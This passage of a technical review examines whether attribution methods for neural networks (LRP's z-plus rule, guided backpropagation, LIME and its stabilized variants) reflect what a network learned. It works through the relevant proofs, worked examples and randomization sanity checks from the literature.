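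Raising alpha and beta puts negative entries into every matrix. With the popular alpha 2, beta 1 setting, the maps still converged. With alpha 5, beta 4, they converged less on VGG-16 but still converged considerably on ResNet-50, and they were noisy. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had reported that alpha 2, beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while alpha 1, beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Given the proof, that stability is not reassuring, because a deeper network gives the z-plus rule more layers in which to converge, and a converged map is very stable.

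### What Deep Taylor Decomposition permits

Montavon and colleagues derived LRP's z-plus rule from a Taylor expansion at each neuron, and a later overview by Holzinger and colleagues cited LRP's theoretical basis as a reason to trust it. Sixt and Landgraf examined whether the derivation supports the rule.

A first-order expansion is exact for a ReLU network only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. In deep networks these regions can be very small. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer, as Deep Taylor Decomposition does, cannot enlarge the region of allowed root points.

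They then distinguish two cases. Suppose the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. The layer-by-layer procedure then gives, up to a term for the relevance at the root x̃,

a_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂S/∂x_i

With a root of zero, this is gradient times input, so the derivation produces nothing new. One of its purposes was to find something more stable than the gradient.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any attribution if the root points move with the input. For example, a hidden neuron with activation h that adds h to the output has relevance h − h̃, where h̃ is the root point. When h̃ is fixed, raising h by one unit raises the relevance by one unit. But if h̃ falls by nine units for every unit that h rises, the relevance rises by ten units. The expansion in the layer below uses this slope, so it passes down ten times as much relevance. The theory puts no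 limit on the slope, and a user may choose a different one for each neuron.

Being derivable from Deep Taylor Decomposition is no evidence that the z-plus rule is right, since the same derivation could support its competitors. This does not prove the rule wrong; the case against it comes from the convergence result and from counterexamples such as the network whose output ignores b.

The practical version of the theory avoids searching for root points by assuming that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant, but nothing in the procedure keeps the implied root points inside the allowed region. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the root points for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network of three layers with ten units each. None of the four rules they tried kept all its root points in a region where the gradient is the same as at the input, and one rule kept only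 38.7% of them there. Some root points even gave exactly the same output as the input, so the step from one to the other cannot explain the output. These failures in a small untrained network are enough to refute a guarantee, but the percentages may differ for trained classifiers.

Gu and colleagues had shown that including all the higher-order terms of the expansion leads to the same rules if one accepts the theory's assumption about relevance, so the fault does not come from poor approximation at a single neuron.

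### A map of the right object for the wrong answer

Arras and colleagues (2022) reported a result that seemed to contradict the convergence theorem. They applied LRP to a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that the z-plus rule highlighted the objects relevant to the question particularly well. They suggested that convergence might become a problem only in networks with very many layers.

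Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 sets of z-plus maps. The map did not visibly change when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer instead of the right one, but it did change when they asked a different question about the same picture.

The design of the network explains both observations. The network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of image positions before the later layers process them, so a different question changes the activations, and with them the z-plus matrices. The choice of answer enters only at the end of the network, where it can't affect the maps. The maps therefore show where the picture matches the question. This is useful, but the maps would not change if someone retrained the last layers to answer "cube" wherever the network now answers "sphere".

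### Whether the maps show the information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation of maps from guided backpropagation, z-plus and similar rules in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They propose that the maps show the input information that the network used in its decision, rather than scores for the inputs. This would explain why the maps look like the image.

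Zheng and colleagues treat these methods as one family, in which each rule drops some terms from the ordinary gradient so that the remaining signal agrees better with the layer's activations. They measure agreement by the cosine similarity between a map and the image, and prove two theorems. The first extends the image-recovery result of Nie and colleagues to the whole family, and from normally distributed weights to weights drawn from any distribution that favours no direction. In the second, a signal aligned with one layer's activations produces a better-aligned signal in the layer below if the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

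Experiments on VGG-16 agree with much of this. The more layers used one of the modified rules, the more the map resembled the image. Random weights spread evenly around a ring gave about the same alignment as normally distributed ones, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, gave less. Trained networks showed weaker alignment than random ones, and their weight vectors were further from meeting the theorem's conditions, so the theory is most accurate for untrained networks.

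Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment as evidence against the rank-1 explanation. They set most weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues argue that this would not happen if the maps were insensitive to every change in the upper layers. But Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, and deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce such matrices. The theorem therefore largely does not apply to this experiment.

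Another of the 2025 experiments fits both accounts. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of the nonzero ones. Both gave the same map when the pass started from high layers. A theory of convergence predicts this, since it implies that the starting vector hardly matters.

The larger problem is that the word "used" is too strong. The theorems show that the maps are built from the weights of active neurons, but an active neuron need not affect the output. In the four-filter network above, guided backpropagation returns the whole patch although the output is always 0. In an untrained network, the map shows nearly the entire photograph, and it would be odd to say that the decision used all of it. "Information that reached active neurons" describes the maps better. The maps can still be informative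 for trained networks, because background that disappears from the map has probably failed to activate the higher layers.

To show that the maps matter for decisions, Zheng and colleagues rescaled guided backpropagation maps to the range of ordinary pixels and fed them back into the network as images. They scored how closely the last layer's contributions to the chosen class matched those for the original:

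score = 1 − ‖v* A* − v A‖₁ / ‖v A‖₁

Here A is the features entering the last layer, v is the weights of the class, the star marks the values for the map, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network that was 92.47% accurate, the scores formed two groups, and images with high scores were more often classified correctly. A low score is therefore perhaps a useful warning sign of an error. The result is weaker evidence that the map explains the decision, because an exact copy of the original image would receive the highest possible score, 1.

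## Repeated runs and mathematical analysis of LIME

The proofs about backward rules do not apply to LIME, which never sends a signal back through the network. LIME instead fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked images, and this can go wrong in three ways. Two runs may mask the image differently and so give different explanations. The linear model may be unable to reproduce the network's outputs. The masked images may also be unlike anything the network saw in training. Using more samples fixes only the first problem.

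### How LIME explains an image

After cutting the image into patches, known as superpixels, LIME draws random masks. A mask z has one entry per patch, with z_j = 1 if patch j stays and z_j = 0 if a plain colour replaces it. The network scores each masked image, and each score f(z) gets a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the masked image is to the original. Finally, LIME chooses the constant β_0 and the coefficients β_j that minimise

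Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_j)² + λ · Σ_j β_j²

The last term, called a ridge penalty, pulls the coefficients towards zero. The coefficient β_j is the attribution of patch j.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) greyed out the missing patches and used a different penalty, the lasso, to select a few patches before the fit. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's later defaults, which differ from that setup. Recent studies often change these defaults again, including *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026).

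| Choice left to the user | Default for images | Other settings in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| How to cut the image | Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position | SLIC (another superpixel method), a grid, boxes around text |
| Chance of keeping a patch | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Replacement colour | Average colour of the patch | Black, grey, average colour of the image |
| Number of masks | 1,000 | 100 to 8,000 |
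| Measure of distance | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
| Kernel width (how slowly the weight falls with distance) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Penalty | Ridge, λ = 1 | None, or lasso |
| Patches shown | The five with the largest positive coefficients | Up to ten |

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the weights, but the default weights are mild. If a mask removes a share t of the patches, its weight is

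π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 · 0.25²))

This weight is 0.98 for a mask that removes a tenth of the patches and 0.50 for one that removes half. Random masks nearly always remove about half. With 60 patches, the chance that a mask removes six or fewer is about one in 20 billion. So by default LIME describes how the network behaves on images with about half their patches missing, and gives these images roughly equal weight.

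### A fitting error with two regions

Suppose a network outputs 1 when two regions are both present and 0 otherwise. With all four masks weighted equally and no penalty, the best linear fit is

−1/4 + z_1/2 + z_2/2

| Regions present | Network | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3/4 |
| One | 0 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 |

The fit predicts 3/4 for the full image, where the network gives 1, so it lacks local accuracy. More samples would not help, because the fit already uses every possible mask.

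Stronger weighting reduces this error but changes the attributions. If the full image has weight 1, each mask with one region missing has weight w, and the empty mask has weight w², then both coefficients are 1/(1 + w) and the prediction for the full image is 1 − w²/(1 + w)². With w = ½, the coefficients rise to ⅔ and the prediction to 8/9. As w approaches zero, each coefficient approaches 1, the effect of deleting that region alone. The kernel width therefore affects both the accuracy of the fit and whether LIME's coefficients measure an average over many combinations or the effect of a single deletion.

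Garreau and Mardaoui studied a more general version, a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough. If the shape lies inside one patch, LIME correctly gives that patch 1 and all others 0. If the shape is spread over p patches and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly, which is true, but the total also shrinks:

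| Patches containing the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum | Prediction for the full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 |

The coefficient halves even if only a few pixels of the shape spill into a second patch. Small changes in the patch boundaries can therefore change the explanation while the network stays the same. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that, in practice, noise in an image changes how superpixels form and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. It proposes letting users outline the patches by hand.

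### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of masks grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, for which Garreau and Mardaoui derived a formula. It ignores the penalty, which has little effect with 1,000 masks and the default weights. For a very wide kernel the formula reduces to

β_j = 2 · (average of f over masks that keep patch j − average of f over all masks)

In the two-region example, the averages are ½ and ¼, so the coefficient is ½, as above. The coefficients are also linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

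The theorem guarantees convergence, but the number of masks it proves sufficient is too large to be practical. That number grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 · 10²⁷. LIME needs far fewer masks in simple cases. In experiments on handwritten digits, 1,000 masks gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

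LIME recovers the right answer for linear models, whatever the kernel width. If pixel u has value x_u, weight a_u and replacement value r_u, then

β_j = Σ_u a_u · (x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels of patch j

If the replacement is black and black has a value of 0, this weight equals gradient times input summed over the patch. By default, LIME instead replaces each pixel with the patch's average colour, and the weight can then be zero for a patch that matters. For example, suppose a model adds up brightness and a patch has pixel values 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The patch adds 2.8 to the score, but replacing each pixel with the average, 0.7, leaves the score unchanged, so LIME gives the patch a weight of 0. Superpixels are nearly uniform in colour by design, so replacing them with their average is a questionable way to represent their absence. Using more masks doesn't help here either, and the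 linear fit is already perfect.

For non-linear models, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. They measured how much the two methods' top five patches overlapped using the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, where random choice would give about 0.05. The two methods therefore agree closely for smooth models, but much less for the deep networks people want to explain.

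### How the kernel width can erase a feature

LIME works differently on tables of numbers. It divides the range of each variable into four boxes with equal shares of the training data, and the linear model sees only whether a sample falls into the same box as the case being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients for a linear function Σ_j a_j x_j:

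β_j = a_j · (weighted average of x_j inside the box − weighted average of x_j outside it)

LIME therefore ignores variables with a_j = 0, as it should. But the difference in brackets can also be zero for a variable with a large a_j. The kernel width determines the centre of the weighted samples. If that centre is exactly in the middle of the box, the samples above and below the box balance, and LIME ignores this variable too.

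For example, suppose a variable follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and has the value 0.5. This value falls in the box from 0 to 0.674, whose middle is 0.337. With kernel width ν, the weighted samples centre on 0.5/(1 + ν²), which equals 0.337 when ν is about 0.70. At that width, LIME gives the variable a coefficient of zero, however strongly the model depends on it.

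Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the function 10x_1 − 10x_2, with eight other variables that the function ignores. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both variables matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second variable disappeared from the explanation. They also proved that, even when the function is linear, the linear model's prediction for the explained case generally has an error that does not shrink with more samples.

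They measured distance between the actual values, whereas the default software only compares the boxes they fall into. If weights depend only on boxes, the kernel width cancels out of the formula for a linear function. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version and confirmed that, for a linear function, its coefficients are proportional to the function's own. For models that split the input space into regions, such as decision trees, they found potentially misleading artefacts. The risk of erasing a feature therefore applies to a natural variant of LIME for tables. It doesn't carry over to linear models on images, where the kernel width has no effect.

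### How much repeated runs disagree

Later measurements have often found that LIME's explanations vary between runs, although Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a tumour classifier 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples each time and selecting the top five of 30 variables. Only three variables appeared in every run. For a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from hospital records, with 600 input values, the top-five lists from 20 runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, which corresponds to two lists sharing about two variables or fewer.

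Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet images. Even with over 2,000 masks, the lists of the top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, which means they shared about 11 patches. They attribute this variation to very small weights. With 20 patches, half of them removed, their formula gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the ridge penalty outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero.

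This diagnosis seems to conflict with Garreau and Mardaoui, who found the penalty negligible. The findings differ because the two papers measure distance differently, though both call 0.25 the default width. Tan and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance between masks, while Garreau and Mardaoui report cosine distance as the default, which gives the same mask a weight of 0.50. The very poor agreement that Tan and colleagues found therefore probably overstates the problem for software that uses cosine distance.

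Two measurements from 2026 show how much the agreement between repeated LIME runs depends on the images and the patches. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained 100 images ten times each and compared the rankings of the ten patches with the largest average attributions. Kendall's W, an index of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for LIME, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. Telnoff and colleagues compared all patches on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and found much lower agreement when LIME used its default superpixels. They also reported R², the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's linear model reproduces.

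| Way of cutting the page | Rank correlation between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Boxes around text only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Text boxes plus 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes plus 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Finer grids gave less stable results, probably because LIME had to estimate more coefficients. SLIC was far more stable than Quickshift but fitted the network worse. High stability is easy to get with few patches, and a single patch covering the whole page would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Still, Telnoff and colleagues report that coarse cuts based on the page's layout revealed the classifier's reliance on printed identification codes, a known shortcut in this collection that superpixels often obscured.

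### What the stabilized versions change

The obvious remedy is to draw more samples, but each one requires running the network. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 masks for an image classifier, and that three such runs on a photograph of a dog gave noticeably different explanations. In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues group S-LIME, BayLIME and OptiLIME with LIME as one family of methods that differ in how they sample and stabilize explanations.

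S-LIME decides how many samples are enough. It adds variables to the linear model one at a time, always choosing the one most correlated with the part of the output not yet explained. Before each choice, it tests whether the leading variable would probably beat the runner-up again on fresh samples. If not, it increases the sample size from n to

n′ = n · (required lead / observed lead)²

with both leads measured in standard errors. If 1,000 samples give a lead of 1 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME asks for about 2,700. For the two sepsis patients, it raised the top-five Jaccard index to 1.0 and 0.78, with a limit of 100,000 samples. Zhou and colleagues state that they address only sampling noise, and warn that a linear model with a few variables may not suit a recurrent network at all.

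BayLIME combines the samples with a prior estimate, for example from Grad-CAM or from explanations of similar inputs. For a single numerical variable and n samples of equal weight w, the result is

λ/(λ + αwn) · prior estimate + αwn/(λ + αwn) · estimate from the samples

Here λ is the confidence in the prior estimate and α is the precision of the data. With λ/α = 200, w = 1 and n = 200, the prior estimate determines half of the result before the run begins. Repeated runs therefore agree more closely, even if the prior estimate is wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior estimate could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Without prior information, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

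Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found that widening the kernel on a curved function of one variable made the coefficients more stable but worsened the fit. OptiLIME lets the user set a target for R², such as 0.9, and searches for the largest width that meets it. Visani and colleagues also argue against the ridge penalty, which helps with noisy data, because a network's outputs contain no noise. With a narrow kernel and a ridge penalty, stability and fit can both be poor, as in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, where R² was close to zero. Choosing a width remains difficult, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes it as still under discussion among researchers.

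Tan and colleagues' own remedy is to draw masks close to the original image more often, instead of drawing them evenly and then giving most of them tiny weights. They prove that far fewer samples are then enough. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more, but this does not strictly follow, because both theorems show only how many samples are enough, not how many are necessary.

They report stable results with 200 to 400 masks at a width of 0.25, but their formula gives each patch about a one in nine million chance of being removed at that width. Nearly every "masked" image would be identical to the original. If the experiment followed the formula, its stability is not evidence of which patches matter. At a width of 1, the formula keeps 73% of patches, which is a more sensible test. Their method still needed fewer samples than LIME at that width.

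### Poor fit and unnatural images

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear model may fit badly even close to the input. They also gave an example of behaviour that no model based on patches can capture: a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone belongs to the whole image. They recommended estimating the fit and showing it to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* does this for each image and takes the result into account when interpreting the maps. Checking the fit matters for documents, where R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.57 and the linear model missed about half of the variation or more under most ways of cutting the page.

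A more flexible model can fit better than LIME's linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) used a curved model and drew its samples from a ball around the case being explained. On tabular data, including medical and wine measurements, this gave smaller and less variable errors than LIME. However, a curved model doesn't have one coefficient per variable, so the method needs a further rule to turn the model into attributions.

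Even a perfect fit describes only the images that LIME generated. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that the typical distance between these images and the original was 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector, about the same as if half of the pixels had been blacked out. A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond to the edges of the missing patches or to the replacement colour, and using a larger sample only measures this response more precisely. Sarpong and Commey list such unnatural inputs among the common causes of misleading attributions, and note that people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

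One remedy is to fill the gaps with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced LIME-G, which uses a generative model to fill the removed patches but otherwise leaves LIME unchanged. The images look more natural, but a patch that LIME treats as removed may still show the object, because the model fills it with likely content. The explanations also did not become more repeatable. In the comparison on 100 images, *Inpainting Insights* reports a Kendall's W of 0.723 for LIME-G and 0.852 for its own realistic-filling method, both below the 0.889 for ordinary LIME.

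## Experiments that randomize the network or the labels

A method should usually give different explanations for two networks that learned different things. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this requirement. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels. Both tests recompute the saliency map for the same image and compare it with the original. A method whose map stays the same can't help debug a network, because a fault in the weights wouldn't change the map.

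### The two tests

Cascading randomization replaces the learned weights with random ones one layer at a time, from the logits down towards the image, until no learned weights remain. Independent randomization replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform one.

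Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, training each on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

For the label test, a network was trained on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a map is the same for this network and one trained on the correct labels, it cannot reflect anything about how images relate to labels.

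Four numbers measured how alike two maps were:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' attributions, signs included
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- SSIM
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a map

To calibrate these measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 images with maps of random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

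### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed when the weights were randomized and when the networks were trained on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas became more disconnected.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their published maps stayed almost the same throughout the cascade and when any single layer was randomized. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take it for a sensible explanation. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so its failure is unsurprising.

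For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, how much the maps appeared to change depended on the measure of similarity. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and edge histograms also showed that the maps remained similar to the originals. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

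Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure, since it would have failed if judged by SSIM alone. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed at the top of the range, along with that of the two methods that failed. This may be an artefact of Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which can set large areas of the map to zero, because two areas that are both uniformly zero count as identical under SSIM.

### The error in the guided backpropagation results

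Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the experiment, and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random.

In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights. The method is invariant only to the weights of the higher layers, and randomizing the lower layers distorts its map. They add that the map from a fully random network still looks very much like the input image, and that their overall findings stand. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that earlier versions of their paper contain more extreme results.

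The corrected result agrees with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early filters and a random network reproduces the photograph. The paper's most striking illustration shows two virtually indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps of a child's bone X-ray, one from a trained Inception v4 and one from a fully random copy. The bug may have contributed to this similarity, since it produced exactly this kind of agreement.

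### Edges without learning

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. They traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a final sum.

A one-dimensional version shows how this works. Let the filter (u, v) slide along a row of pixels, so that unit i computes ReLU(u · x_i + v · x_{i+1}), and let the output be the sum of all units. The gradient at pixel i is then u if unit i is on, plus v if unit i − 1 is on. For a row with four pixels of brightness 1 followed by four of brightness 3, the gradients at the middle six pixels are:

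| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, filter (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps highlight the edge, even though the two filters are exact opposites. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at an edge, where the pattern of on and off units changes.

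These maps were made with plain gradients, which passed both tests and are the correct derivatives of the two networks. A map that looks like an edge drawing therefore does not prove that the method failed, but a viewer cannot tell from visible edges whether the network has learned anything.

### Why multiplying by the input keeps the picture visible

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a factor that does not depend on the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues showed this factor's influence by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero.

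Suppose an image has four black pixels with value 0 and four white pixels with value 1. Two linear models give each pixel a weight of 1 or −1, but their weights for the white pixels have different signs.

| Model | Weights on the white pixels | Gradient times input, all eight pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Second | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 |

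The rank correlation between the two attributions is 0 if the signs are kept and 1 if absolute values are used. Both attributions are correct for their own model, since a black pixel adds nothing to either score, but a test based on absolute values would fail the method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly that makes this point for Integrated Gradients, which passes the cascading test when the signs are kept.

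Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplier. They randomized an Inception network from the top down and computed Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on, and SSIM was almost half its value with the multiplier. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized.

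The result was different for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so they added up the attributions across the list to get one score per word. After randomization, the scores typically had close to zero similarity to the originals, with or without the multiplier. They suggest that positive and negative values cancel in the sum, and that these lists have no visible structure like the shapes in a photograph.

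They recommend looking at explanations both with and without the multiplier. This is a useful check, but leaving the multiplier out does not fix the method. For a linear model, it gives each pixel's weight instead of its contribution to the output.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

An MNIST image shows a single digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but the map for a random network may highlight it too, because even random filters respond more to strokes than to empty background. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity between the maps is then not evidence for or against the method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs often show one centred object.

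They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses, so the effect of training on the map becomes mixed up with the choice of images. Their remedy is to consider several tasks t that could include the same image x:

effect(x) = Σ_t Pr(t | x) · [map(x, network trained on t) − map(x, random network)]

The original test covers only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which they knew where the relevant evidence was:

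- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a digit with a probability of one half, and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The label was always the class from the first group, which included espresso, while the second group included baboons. An 18-layer ResNet reached about 77% accuracy.

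Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well on these tasks. On the half-digit task, the guided backpropagation map of an ordinary digit clearly differed from the random network's map. On the other two tasks, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label. For an image of an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from a network not trained on the pairs covered both pictures.

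These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They are much weaker evidence against the corrected claim that it ignores the higher layers, because the networks compared also differed in their early layers. A network that learns to ignore baboons may stop responding to them well before its last layers, in which case the baboon would disappear from the map. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores.

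The revised criterion is very lenient, because a method passes if its map differs from that of a random network on some suitable task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that this may be too weak to separate methods usefully, and propose asking which method works better for a given task instead of ruling methods out altogether.

### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues, several of whom developed LRP, accept that an explanation should change when the network does. Their objection is to ranking methods by how much it changes. SSIM compares two maps A and B in small windows, using the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_AB in each window:

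SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps with values from 0 to 1, the usual C₂ is 0.0009, so two maps of independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 have an expected SSIM of about 0.04 at most. A method that draws random dots without using the network would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that noise has a similarity of about zero on all four of their measures.

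Binder and colleagues prove the same for two other measures, rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps. They scaled each map so that its average squared value was 1. Two unrelated maps with a mean of zero then have an average squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. They see this as a sign of noise, because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary almost randomly from one pixel to the next.

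The gradient is an exact derivative, and computing it twice for the same network gives the same map, so it is not noise in the sense of a random draw. The map's large change under randomization could mean that it follows the weights closely or that almost any disturbance scrambles it. The similarity score cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the gradient's excellent score is not evidence that it is better than a method with a moderate score.

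### What random top layers leave in place

The cascade randomizes the top layers first, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for many steps. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the part still trained and g is the randomized part. If φ does not depend on a pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever g is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel zero both before and after randomization, which keeps the two maps somewhat alike.

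Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept everything up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. Lake water, skin and grass stayed irrelevant with every seed, while the outline of the fish, the ball and the hole stayed visible. The irrelevant areas already had little relevance to the activations at layer 12, which comes before the randomized layers.

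Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose a neuron in a randomized layer receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, each large one at least K times as big as any small one. If the large ones together push the neuron up, the chance that the small ones push it up at least as much is no more than

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S))

For K = 10 and equal numbers of small and large activations, the probability is about 3%. If there are nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%. Estimates from the activations of three trained networks also gave low probabilities. In most layers of two of these networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero, and zero activations cannot contribute.

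The theorem covers one neuron, so it only suggests what happens in a whole network. It also concerns size more than sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a strongly active region may switch from supporting the class to opposing it. This is another reason to keep the signs when comparing maps.

Skip connections cause a separate problem for independent randomization, because a block's input can bypass the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their earlier values, and the LRP map hardly changed. The relevance that passed through the random weights changed a lot, but most of the relevance went through the skip connection. The map should stay similar in this case, because the network's output stayed similar.

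It is still a flaw for a map to be practically identical for different classes. The argument about φ explains why two maps share their zeros, but not why they would rank all the remaining pixels the same way, as the z-plus maps of Sixt and colleagues nearly did. Other methods' maps differed much more in the same comparison, so maps for different classes need not be nearly identical.

### The conflict with removal tests

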